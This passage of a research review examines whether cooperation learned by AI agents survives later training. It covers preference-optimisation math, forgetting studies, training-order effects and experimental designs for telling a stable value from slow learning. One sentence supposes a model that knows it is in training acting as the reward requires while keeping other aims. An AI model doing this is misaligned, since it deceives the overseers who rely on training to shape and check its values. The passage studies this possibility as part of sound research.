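The mathematics helps to explain why such pairs have little effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods they tested, minimises

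−log σ( β · [ r(preferred) − r(rejected) ] )

Here r is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since the start of this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Only the difference between the two answers counts, so a stance that contributes equally to both cancels out. In supervised fine-tuning it doesn't cancel, because the model imitates everything in an answer, including its stance. Two training stages can therefore affect cooperation very differently even if neither is aimed at it.

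To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of answers with opposite stances. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points, and SimPO, a related method, raised it by 15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it included a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model; a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

Training data written by another model can carry that model's values, even when the data were chosen for a neutral purpose. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a new model picked up an older model's intentions from its written reasoning, even though the experimenters had removed every case where the older model acted on them. A coding dataset written by a cooperative model might therefore help maintain cooperation. If so, training on it would not be a clean test of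 what happens when training neglects cooperation.

### How much ordinary training pipelines forget

Experiments on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, often find severe forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, list ten earlier studies of language models, seven of which reported high forgetting. When they compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after widely used kinds of training, they found less forgetting in most pairs.

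Harmon and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Average accuracy can hide such losses. If 15% of answers change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 10 points. Lucky guesses inflate the count, so the researchers subtracted the number of such changes expected from guessing. If the test in this example has four options and accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2 points, which leaves 13% forgotten.

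Instruction tuning generally caused low to moderate forgetting (up to about 20% of questions), with higher rates for knowledge and culture. Larger models tended to forget less. Reasoning training starting from pretrained models gave similar results, except for one mathematics model that forgot substantially more. Some models trained on large, narrow sets of coding problems also forgot a lot, while those trained on a broader mix forgot less. Coding training therefore does not protect earlier learning in general, though it did less harm than helpfulness training in the compassion experiment.

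These tests measured knowledge and reasoning, not values. Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in format, such as answering with a number when the test expected a letter. The method would still be useful for studying cooperation, because a model could stop cooperating in some situations and start in others while its average cooperation rate stayed the same. Only a comparison of individual situations would reveal this.

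### Cooperation across training stages

*Coopshift* is the only one of these studies that measures cooperation itself. Liu and colleagues had each model play against copies of itself, with a prompt that gave a 99% chance of another round and asked for the most points in the long run. The table averages their results for each training stage over four payoff settings, with up to forty past rounds visible:

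| Game | What cooperating means | Pretraining only | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Joining a project that pays only if enough players join | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Paying for a benefit that one volunteer can secure for everyone | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Common pool | Taking less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Public goods | Contributing to a pool that all players share | 58% | 38% | 37% |
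| Donation game | Paying to benefit the other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |

Most of the drop in cooperation had already occurred by the end of training on example answers, the stage that also had the largest effect on expressed values in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. At that stage, cooperation fell by about 10 points in Assurance, where joining is the best choice if enough others join, and by 20 to 40 points in the other games.

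The fine-tuned models' lower cooperation rates may partly reflect closer attention to the stated goal, rather than a loss of cooperation because later training didn't reinforce it. Fine-tuning teaches models to follow instructions, and the instruction here was to earn points. The fine-tuned models also responded more to the payoffs. In the public goods game, halving the return on contributions lowered cooperation by about 3 points in the pretrained models and by about 10 in the fine-tuned ones.

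Later training on something else can also increase cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven training stages. A late stage of reinforcement learning on instruction following raised its average cooperation in both single decisions and repeated play. Results also depend on the type of test. In single public goods decisions, models trained on preferences or rewards cooperated 8.6 points more than models trained only on example answers, but over 200 rounds they cooperated slightly less.

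Some AI agents helped others even when this lowered their own score. One hypothesis is that they learned to do so from earlier training on a shared reward.

### Whether the order of training matters

Path dependence across training stages means that the same data in a different order produce a different model. Suppose a single number represents how cooperative a model is. One stage moves it a fraction a of the way towards a target x, and another moves it a fraction b of the way towards a target y. Putting the first of these stages last instead of first changes the result by

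ab(x − y)

For example, suppose one stage teaches full cooperation (x = 1), the other teaches none (y = 0), and each moves the model halfway to its target. A model that starts at 0 ends at 0.5 if the cooperative stage comes last and at 0.25 if it comes first. Order makes no difference if the targets are the same, and little difference if either stage has only a small effect.

Results from *OrthAlign* (2025) fit this pattern. The method trains a model to be harmless and helpful in separate stages, with updates designed not to interfere with each other. Each trait still scored higher when it was trained last. Harmlessness was 92.7% when trained last and 88.1% when trained first, while helpfulness was 71.1% when trained last and 61.9% when trained first. The average of the two scores was similar in either order, at 79.6% with harmlessness first and 77.3% with helpfulness first.

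Order matters even less when the stages change different parameters. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) describes a model that learned question answering and summarisation with separate adapters. Reversing the order or alternating between the tasks changed the scores by at most 0.2 points. In the constitutional mid-training study, the order in which different groups of values appeared in training also had little lasting effect.

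Differences between single runs are harder to interpret. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compares both orders of a model's last two training stages. The results of the two orders differed by 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread among three repeated runs of one order. The other order was run only once, so the comparison does not establish that order caused the difference.

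The one-number model leaves out another kind of path dependence. In it, two networks with the same number behave identically and respond identically to further training, but large networks can behave alike and still differ internally. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that models with matching instruction following, refusals and capabilities after supervised fine-tuning diverged when given the same DPO training. The difference originated at the end of pretraining and appeared only when safety data came last. It nearly disappeared when this final portion was only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training.

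Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that identical fine-tuning could lead two models to adopt different values if they had mid-trained on documents about different behaviour specifications. This shows that earlier training affects what later training teaches, but the models had seen different data, so the result does not test whether the order of training matters. *Fresh in memory* (2025) provides evidence that order itself leaves a trace in a model's internal activations, though such a trace need not affect behaviour. A simple classifier given those activations could tell material from the first of six training stages from material in the last with about 85% accuracy. When the model trained on all the material mixed together, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

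An experimenter could test for both kinds of path dependence in cooperation by training some copies of a model on a shared-reward game and then on coding, and others in the reverse order, with several runs of each. If the two groups cooperated at different rates right after this training, it might only mean that the most recent training had the strongest effect. The experimenter could then select copies from the two groups that cooperated equally often and train them further, rewarding each copy only for its own payoff. If one group consistently stopped cooperating sooner, the order of training would have left a difference that didn't show up in the first test.

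## How to tell a stable value from slow learning

Suppose an agent has learned to cooperate, the incentive ends, and the agent still cooperates after 5,000 further updates. Concluding that it now values cooperation relies on a premise that usually goes unstated. So does concluding, if it had begun to defect, that it had only ever cooperated for the reward.

### From persistence to a value

Spelled out, the first argument is:

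1. The agent learned to cooperate because cooperating brought more reward.
2. Cooperating no longer brings more reward than defecting, and training continues.
3. The agent still cooperates.
4. An agent that cooperated only for reward would have stopped by now.
5. Therefore the agent cooperates for its own sake.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a one-parameter learner driven only by reward can stay above 99% cooperation for most of its decline, and a network that can no longer learn may never stop cooperating. The second premise can also fail, as it did for the Stag Hunt agents, whose partners kept cooperation advantageous.

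Philosophers and psychologists made similar arguments about people. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), observed that people first want money for what it buys and may come to want it for itself. He thought the same could happen with virtue. But he also noticed that people keep doing some things only out of habit after the original motive has gone: "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself".

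Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, treated persistence as evidence of a new motive. His examples include a man who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for it as a wealthy banker, and industrial workers who kept up a faster pace after the special incentives for it had ended. Critics objected that if practice turned activities into motives, the best-practised skills should have the strongest pull, yet people don't walk or get dressed just because they are good at it. Allport replied that only skills still being perfected act as motives. By that standard, an agent that cooperates in 99.9% of rounds of a two-move game has little left to perfect, so its persistence would be a poor sign of a motive.

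Psychologists now often draw nearly the opposite conclusion from persistence. In an outcome devaluation experiment, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with poison. Psychologists say the animal was pursuing a goal if it stops pressing, and call the pressing a habit if it carries on. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that animals stop after moderate training but carry on after extensive training, so extra practice alone can produce persistence. Behaviour also lasts longer after rewards stop if it used to earn a reward only some of the time rather than every time, as *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes. One explanation is that an animal used to going unrewarded needs more failures to notice the change.

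Behaviour may also persist because the reward never lost its value. Earlier studies had people eat a snack until they were full and then checked whether they kept pressing a key to earn more of it. Many did, even after a single day of training, and some researchers concluded that habits form very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some participants wanted the snack for later. They instead used two monetary rewards and turned one into a loss. Most of their 107 participants then adjusted their behaviour. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the change.

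An experimenter who removes a bonus for cooperating should check that cooperating no longer earns more than defecting. If the agent's partners retaliate, defecting may still earn less even without the bonus. One way to check is to make a frozen copy of the agent defect for a few hundred rounds against the same partners and compare its earnings with those of a cooperating copy.

Researchers have also inferred values from persistent cooperation in language models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games that included a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who defects in the last round cannot be punished in a later one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine and in none in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests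 that cooperation is a "terminal value" for the Claude models, meaning something valued for its own sake, but adds that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. The models' weights were also fixed, so the study did not test whether cooperation survives continued training.

An agent that cooperates may value cooperation itself or only the reward it brings, and an experimenter who watches its choices has trouble telling which. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the same problem for an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching what she chooses. When she chooses vegetables, she may enjoy them or may only want to be healthy. Common methods of learning a person's goals do not separate the two, and the paper constructs a case in which even slight confusion between means and ends leads to very bad outcomes.

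### From decay to "it was only instrumental"

The second argument runs in the other direction:

1. The incentive to cooperate ended, and training continued.
2. The agent stopped cooperating.
3. An agent that valued cooperation would have continued.
4. Therefore the agent had only ever cooperated for the reward.

The third premise is the doubtful one here. Training can destroy cooperation even while cooperation is still advantageous, and the loss may not be permanent. In the trading game of Hao and colleagues, three of the 60 open runs that had lost cooperation at the largest reward scale were cooperating again when training ended.

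An agent may also stop cooperating in the training game without losing what it had learned. In psychology, extinction is the fading of a learned behaviour after its reward ends. According to the review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), extinction mostly adds new learning that suppresses the behaviour, mainly in the setting where the extinction took place. This may or may not hold for neural networks, but it would be worth testing an agent in other games before concluding that its cooperation has gone.

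A more basic objection is that training can change a real value. If an agent valued cooperation on Monday and thousands of updates removed that value by Friday, its defection on Friday is weak evidence about what it valued on Monday. Similarly, a person who becomes dishonest after years in a corrupt office may have been honest before.

The objection is sound, but it is little help to anyone who has to rely on the agent. A value that disappears as fast as an ordinary habit gives no more assurance about future behaviour than the habit would. Decay is much better evidence about whether the agent will keep cooperating than about whether it once valued cooperation. Mill thought that reliability comes from habit. He wanted people to practise virtue until it no longer depended on pleasure or pain, because he did not trust those feelings to keep conduct constant. By the same reasoning, a deeply trained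 habit of cooperating could be more dependable than a weakly held value.

A model that knows it is in training might also behave as the reward requires while keeping other aims, so it could cooperate without valuing cooperation or stop cooperating while still valuing it.

### One experiment with five comparisons

A single run can't separate these explanations, but a set of matched runs could. The experimenter would start with agents that cooperate 99% of the time because cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting. The experimenter would then change the payoffs so that defecting earns 1 point more, continue training, and count the updates until cooperation falls below 50%. Each of the following comparisons would need several independent runs:

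- (a) agents for which cooperating still pays, to detect cooperation lost for other reasons
- (b) a neutral habit, such as using the left door, which the agent follows 99% of the time before the other door starts to earn 1 point more
- (c) agents trained to defect 99% of the time, for which cooperating then starts to earn 1 point more
- (d) fixed partners, whose moves do not depend on the agent and against whom defecting pays
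- (e) payoff gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 points

Suppose cooperation lasts for a long time in the main run. The possible explanations then make these predictions about the other runs:

| Comparison | Slow learning | Hysteresis through partners | Loss of plasticity | Stable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Neutral habit | Lasts about as long as cooperation | Fades sooner | Also lasts | Fades sooner |
| (c) Trained defector | Switches after a similar delay | May keep defecting if its partners defect | Keeps defecting | Switches sooner than the cooperator |
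| (d) Fixed partners | Cooperation fades after a delay | Cooperation fades | Cooperation lasts | Cooperation lasts |
| (e) Larger payoff gap | Cooperation fades sooner | Cooperation collapses once defecting pays against a cooperator | Little change | Cooperation lasts up to some size of gap |

The table leaves out comparison (a) because cooperation should last there under all four explanations. If cooperation does not last, the experimenter should first fix the training.

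Comparing cooperation with the neutral habit distinguishes a stable value from slow learning, but it can't rule out hysteresis, which also predicts that the habit will fade before cooperation does. Training the agent with fixed partners can rule out hysteresis, since an agent that had kept cooperating only because its partners did would then learn to defect.

With a trained defector for comparison, there is no need to calculate how long an ordinary learner should take to switch, which the one-parameter formula failed to predict for the agents of Baumann and colleagues. Under any learning rule that treats the two moves alike, an agent at 99% cooperation and one at 99% defection should take about equally long to switch when the payoff gaps are equal.

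A difference between them could still have another cause. In games such as Clean Up, cooperating and defecting take different skills, and one may be harder to learn. Language models often tend to cooperate because of earlier training, so a model trained to defect could quickly switch back to cooperating. It would still be unclear whether that earlier tendency is itself a value.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the one-parameter formula gives delays of about 21,600, 10,800 and 5,400 updates for payoff gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, so the delay halves each time the gap doubles. This does not hold for every algorithm, and under standard GRPO the size of the gap may hardly matter. The experimenter could test the neutral habit with the same three gaps to see how the algorithm responds.

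The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a stable value resists training better than a habit that makes cooperation equally likely. But a value might work only by making defection extremely rare. Policy gradient updates don't depend on an agent's reasons, so such a value would last exactly as long as a habit that made defection equally rare, and the comparisons in the table could not distinguish the two.

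A version of the devaluation test might show whether an agent cooperates out of concern for its partner or from habit. The experimenter could leave the cooperative move and its cost in place but stop it from helping the partner, and let the agent see this. A frozen agent that cooperates out of concern should stop making the move, while one acting from habit should continue. The utilitarian models of Tennant and colleagues did something like continuing from habit when they kept cooperating where it lowered the total payoff.

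### Restoring the incentive

If cooperation disappears, the experimenter can restore the incentive and measure how quickly it returns. This measure comes from research on human memory. In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he learned lists of nonsense syllables and later timed himself relearning them. As Murre and Chessa (2022) explain in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, he defined savings as

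savings = (L − L_t)/L

Here L is the time he first needed to learn a list, and L_t is the time he needed to relearn it after a delay t. If relearning takes half as long, savings are 0.5. In one experiment, a set of lists took him 1,270 seconds to learn from scratch but 454 seconds if he had repeated them 64 times the day before.

The Rescorla-Wagner model, an influential early model of conditioning, treated extinction as unlearning. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this assumption wrong because extinguished responses can return after a pause, after the animal meets the reward again, or when it goes back to the place where it first learned them.

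Two animals that have both completely stopped responding to a cue can still differ in what they remember about it. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, taught mice that either of two tones might bring sugar water. The researchers then stopped rewarding the first tone until the mice no longer licked in anticipation. Some of the mice heard only that tone during this phase, and when it brought sugar again, they resumed licking within a few trials. Other mice continued to get sugar after the second tone while the first brought nothing. These mice took as long to relearn the first tone as they had taken to learn it, and 40% never relearned it. Fast relearning in the first group showed that the mice remembered that the tone could predict sugar, but not that they valued the tone for itself.

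Hetherington and Seidenberg were the first to use relearning to measure forgetting in neural networks, in 1989, according to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021). *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) found that a network needed less retraining each time it returned to a task. If cooperation behaves similarly, practice alone would make it return faster each time the incentive is switched back on.

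Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured how much earlier learning speeds up relearning in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 576 invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Each fact had three training histories. The model learned the correct answer in the first, saw the same names and answers but never the fact itself in the second, and learned a wrong answer to the same question in the third. The model then trained on about 3,000 other facts, which made it forget much of what it had learned. When Zhou taught it the correct answers again, the facts it had once learned took about 18% fewer updates than the facts it had never learned. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage, so familiarity with the question is unlikely to explain the difference.

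The saving was less than one update out of roughly four. The model had not completely forgotten the facts, since it still gave somewhat higher probability to correct answers it had once learned. The saving remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference, although the adjustment depends on statistical assumptions.

A similar design would work for cooperation. One group of agents would learn to cooperate and then lose the habit, a second would play the same game for equally long with no reason to cooperate, and a third would learn to defect from the start. Relearning would begin once all three groups cooperated at the same low rate. This matching is essential because learning time depends on the starting rate, as the one-parameter learner shows. It first takes 113 units of 1/(ηg) to go from 25% to 99% cooperation. If its cooperation later falls to 1%, it takes 216 units to return to 99%, which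 gives savings of about −0.9. An agent that has never cooperated and starts at 1% also takes 216. The one-parameter learner has no memory apart from its current behaviour, so a difference between matched agents would have to come from something a larger network had retained.

Murre and Chessa mention two reasons for caution. People get better at the whole procedure with practice, and the sizes of different savings are comparable only if learning proceeds at a steady rate, which is clearly not true of the policy gradient agents described earlier. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* adds a third reason, that savings need not come from a lasting trace. People relearned a movement faster than they had first learned it, but the lasting part of their memory was rebuilt no faster than before.

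Even a large saving may reflect only a skill. An agent that once cleaned the river in Clean Up may still know how to reach it and use the cleaning tool, which would help as soon as cleaning was rewarded again. The experimenter could train another agent to clean a river for direct reward with no partner present, extinguish the habit, and then place it in the shared game. If it learned to cooperate as quickly as the former cooperator, the retained skill would be enough to explain the former cooperator's fast return.

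### How much each result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule makes it possible to work out how strong each piece of evidence is:

new odds = old odds × P(result if stable value)/P(result if slow learning)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent still cooperates after 5,000 updates without the incentive. Its partner is fixed and tests have shown that it can still learn, which leaves two explanations, a stable value and slow learning. Before seeing this result, the experimenter had a 20% belief in a stable value, or odds of 1 to 4. If the result had a 95% probability under a stable value and 90% under slow learning, it multiplies the odds by only 1.06, raising the belief from 20% to 21%.

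The next table shows what a result from comparison (b) or (c) would then do. Each row starts again from 21%.

| Result | Probability if stable value | Probability if slow learning | New belief in a stable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Neutral habit fades much sooner than cooperation | 60% | 10% | 61% |
| (b) Neutral habit lasts about as long | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| (c) Trained defector switches much sooner than the cooperator | 50% | 10% | 57% |
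| (c) Trained defector takes about as long | 50% | 90% | 13% |

These results are stronger evidence because they are much more likely under one explanation than the other. Running the main experiment for longer would also help, but only once cooperation had lasted longer than the experimenter would expect from a slow learner.

If the agent had stopped cooperating within the 5,000 updates, that result would have a probability of 5% under a stable value and 10% under slow learning, on the same assumptions, and belief in a stable value would fall from 20% to 11%. A third hypothesis is that the agent had a real value that training could wear away. The loss of cooperation might be just as likely under that hypothesis as under slow learning, in which case the loss would not count against it.

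If the neutral habit faded sooner and the trained defector also switched sooner, multiplying both factors would raise belief in a stable value to 89%. Multiplying them is correct only if the two results are independent under each explanation. They might not be, because training could have fixed cooperation more firmly than the other two behaviours, despite the attempt to match them. If this raised the chance of seeing both results under slow learning from 1% to 5%, while the chance under a stable value stayed at 30%, belief would reach only 61%, the same as after the neutral-habit result alone.
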